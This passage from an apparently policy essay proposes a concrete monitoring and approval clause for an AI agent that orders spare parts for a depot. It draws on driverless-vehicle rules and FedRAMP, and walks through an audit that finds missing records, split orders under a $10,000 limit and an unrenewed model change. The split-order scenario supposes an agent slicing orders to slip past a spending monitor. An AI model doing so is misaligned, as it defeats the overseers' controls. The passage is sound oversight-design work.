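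The list translates fairly directly to the parts agent, where the events are a run beginning or ending, the monitor referring a decision to an officer, the officer overriding the agent, and a tool failing. A rule for agents could require each event to be recorded with a time, a reason and a model version, without prescribing how agents work. It would also need to cover the agent's memory, since the model version alone doesn't identify the agent that placed the order.

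The rules became less prescriptive when regulators moved on to fully driverless vehicles. A UN forum adopted the first international rules for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The summary in *ADS* (2026), from the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists a safety management system, a safety case (an assurance case about safety) and monitoring after deployment. It reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts relied more on these than on strict pass/fail tests. Fixed criteria can test a narrow task like lane keeping but not driving in general, and an office agent's work is probably less bounded still. The drafters did keep specifications for recorded data, which they were still amending in the final version that June, GlobalAutoRegs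 notes.

The vehicle approach relies partly on collisions, which are hard to miss and give investigators a point at which to start reading the record. The split gearbox orders produce no crash, so a recorder that people read only after something visibly goes wrong would be much less useful at the depot.

### A clause for the spare-parts agent

"The Provider shall ensure continuous monitoring" could be rewritten as the clause below. The clause builds on the depot's checkable worksheet answers, and its numbers are again illustrative.

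1. (What) The monitor measures the total value of the agent's orders to each supplier over any 24 hours. The Depot measures the agent's average forecast error over each calendar month.
2. (Records) The Provider records every order the agent attempts, including refusals, with the time, supplier, price, run identifier, model version and outcome. It keeps these records for 12 months where the agent cannot change them, and gives the Depot direct access. The Depot calculates forecast error from its own stock records.
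3. (Threshold) The limits are $10,000 per supplier in 24 hours without an officer's approval, and an average forecast error of 12%.
4. (How often) The monitor checks the spending limit before each order goes out. The Depot calculates forecast error on the first working day of each month.
5. (Who) The Provider runs the monitor. The Depot's duty officer answers its alarms, and the Depot's analyst calculates forecast error.
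6. (Response) The monitor holds any order that would exceed the spending limit, and cancels it if the officer does not approve it within four hours. If forecast error exceeds 12%, an officer must approve every order until the analyst finds the cause.
7. (Failure of the monitor) If the monitor stops or loses records, the gateway blocks all orders and the Provider informs the Depot within one hour.
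8. (Lapse) The agent's approval to place orders lapses after 180 days. It lapses earlier if the agent's model, standing instructions or tools change, if the monitor misses a planted split order in a quarterly drill, or if the post of head of supply is vacant for five working days. The agent may then draft orders, but a clerk must place them.
9. (Owner) The Depot's head of supply owns the approval. That person may renew it only after a copy of the agent, with its current notes, has repeated 200 past cases with an average error of 12% or less and the monitor has passed a new drill.
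10. (General duty) These measures are a minimum. The Provider reports any other behaviour that could cause the Depot loss within two working days of noticing it.

If an approval lapses during a busy week, the agent loses some permissions but stays on, so the depot can still get brake pads. The fresh evidence in line 9 matters because a renewal that needs only a signature would soon become routine.

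Line 8 would also apply each time a vendor's newest model arrived, which could be often under the Pentagon's 30-day goal. But the provider can test the new model on a copy beforehand. If each of the 200 past cases takes two and a half minutes, the test takes a little over eight hours of computer time, and the head of supply can have the results before the switch.

If the depot is military, the clause may also help the provider comply with the June 2026 memorandum, which bars vendors from disabling or modifying an AI system without prior approval. By signing the contract, the government arguably approves in advance the cases in which the provider's monitor may block an order.

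If the monthly calculation and each quarterly drill take an analyst four hours each, the routine work averages only a little over five hours a month. That excludes building the monitor, answering alarms and renewing the approval, but a bidder could estimate all of those from the text.

### What an auditor could check

Suppose an auditor visits in April and asks for three things: the suppliers' invoices for March, the provider's order records, and the signed renewals.

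The auditor finds 412 orders in the invoices but only 409 in the provider's records. The provider has therefore broken line 2, whatever the reason the three are missing. Sorting the invoices by supplier and time shows two $9,000 orders to the same supplier, placed 20 minutes apart on 11 March without an officer's approval. The monitor should have held the second. The model version in the records also changes on 3 March, but the head of supply did not sign the renewal until 9 March. Every order the agent placed by itself in those six days therefore lacked a valid approval, even if the order itself was sensible.

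An auditor can make each of these findings without deciding whether the monitoring was "continuous" or "appropriate". The depot and the provider can dispute the facts, but they agreed on the standard when they signed.

The auditor still couldn't tell from these papers whether the duty officer reads the orders. Richard and colleagues observe that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. They recommend measuring how often people reject the system's recommendations and recording why. The depot could also plant an obviously wrong order, such as one for 4,000 gearboxes, and see whether the officer rejects it.

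### Fixing the form and leaving the values to each project

A framework can't contain ten lines about gearboxes, but its drafters could set the questions for a ten-line form and require every project to fill in its own values.

FedRAMP now partly works this way. Mondaq's *Time For A Change*, a law firm's summary, explains that the 2026 rules largely expect providers to define and justify their own security methods, but standardise the information they share. Kim and colleagues have a little evidence that one form can serve very different AI systems. They applied a single rubric of their own design, with interviews and a report template, to a tool that tags business documents in a large private company and to one that allocates housing assistance in a public agency. The rubric was usable in both cases, and applying it revealed problems specific to each. But the evidence comes from two pilots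 they ran themselves and six interviews with experts, and they describe it as early.

A common form would also let headquarters compare projects. If forty depots complete the same line on spending and 39 write a figure near $10,000, headquarters would have reason to ask the other why it wrote $50,000.

A project team that sets its own monitoring values has an interest in choosing easy ones, which is also a weakness of the "organization-defined" blanks in NIST's continuous-monitoring control. The framework could require a written reason for each value and approval from someone outside the project. It could also set a limit for each class of risk, such as a check at least once a month for any agent that can spend money.

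Small projects may not know what to write. Kim and colleagues point out that many organisations lack the capacity to design their own assurance process. Default values would help if they worked like FedRAMP's "should", where the default applies unless the project justifies a different value. If a team has no view on how often to check an agent's orders and leaves the line blank, an auditor can still hold it to the default interval.
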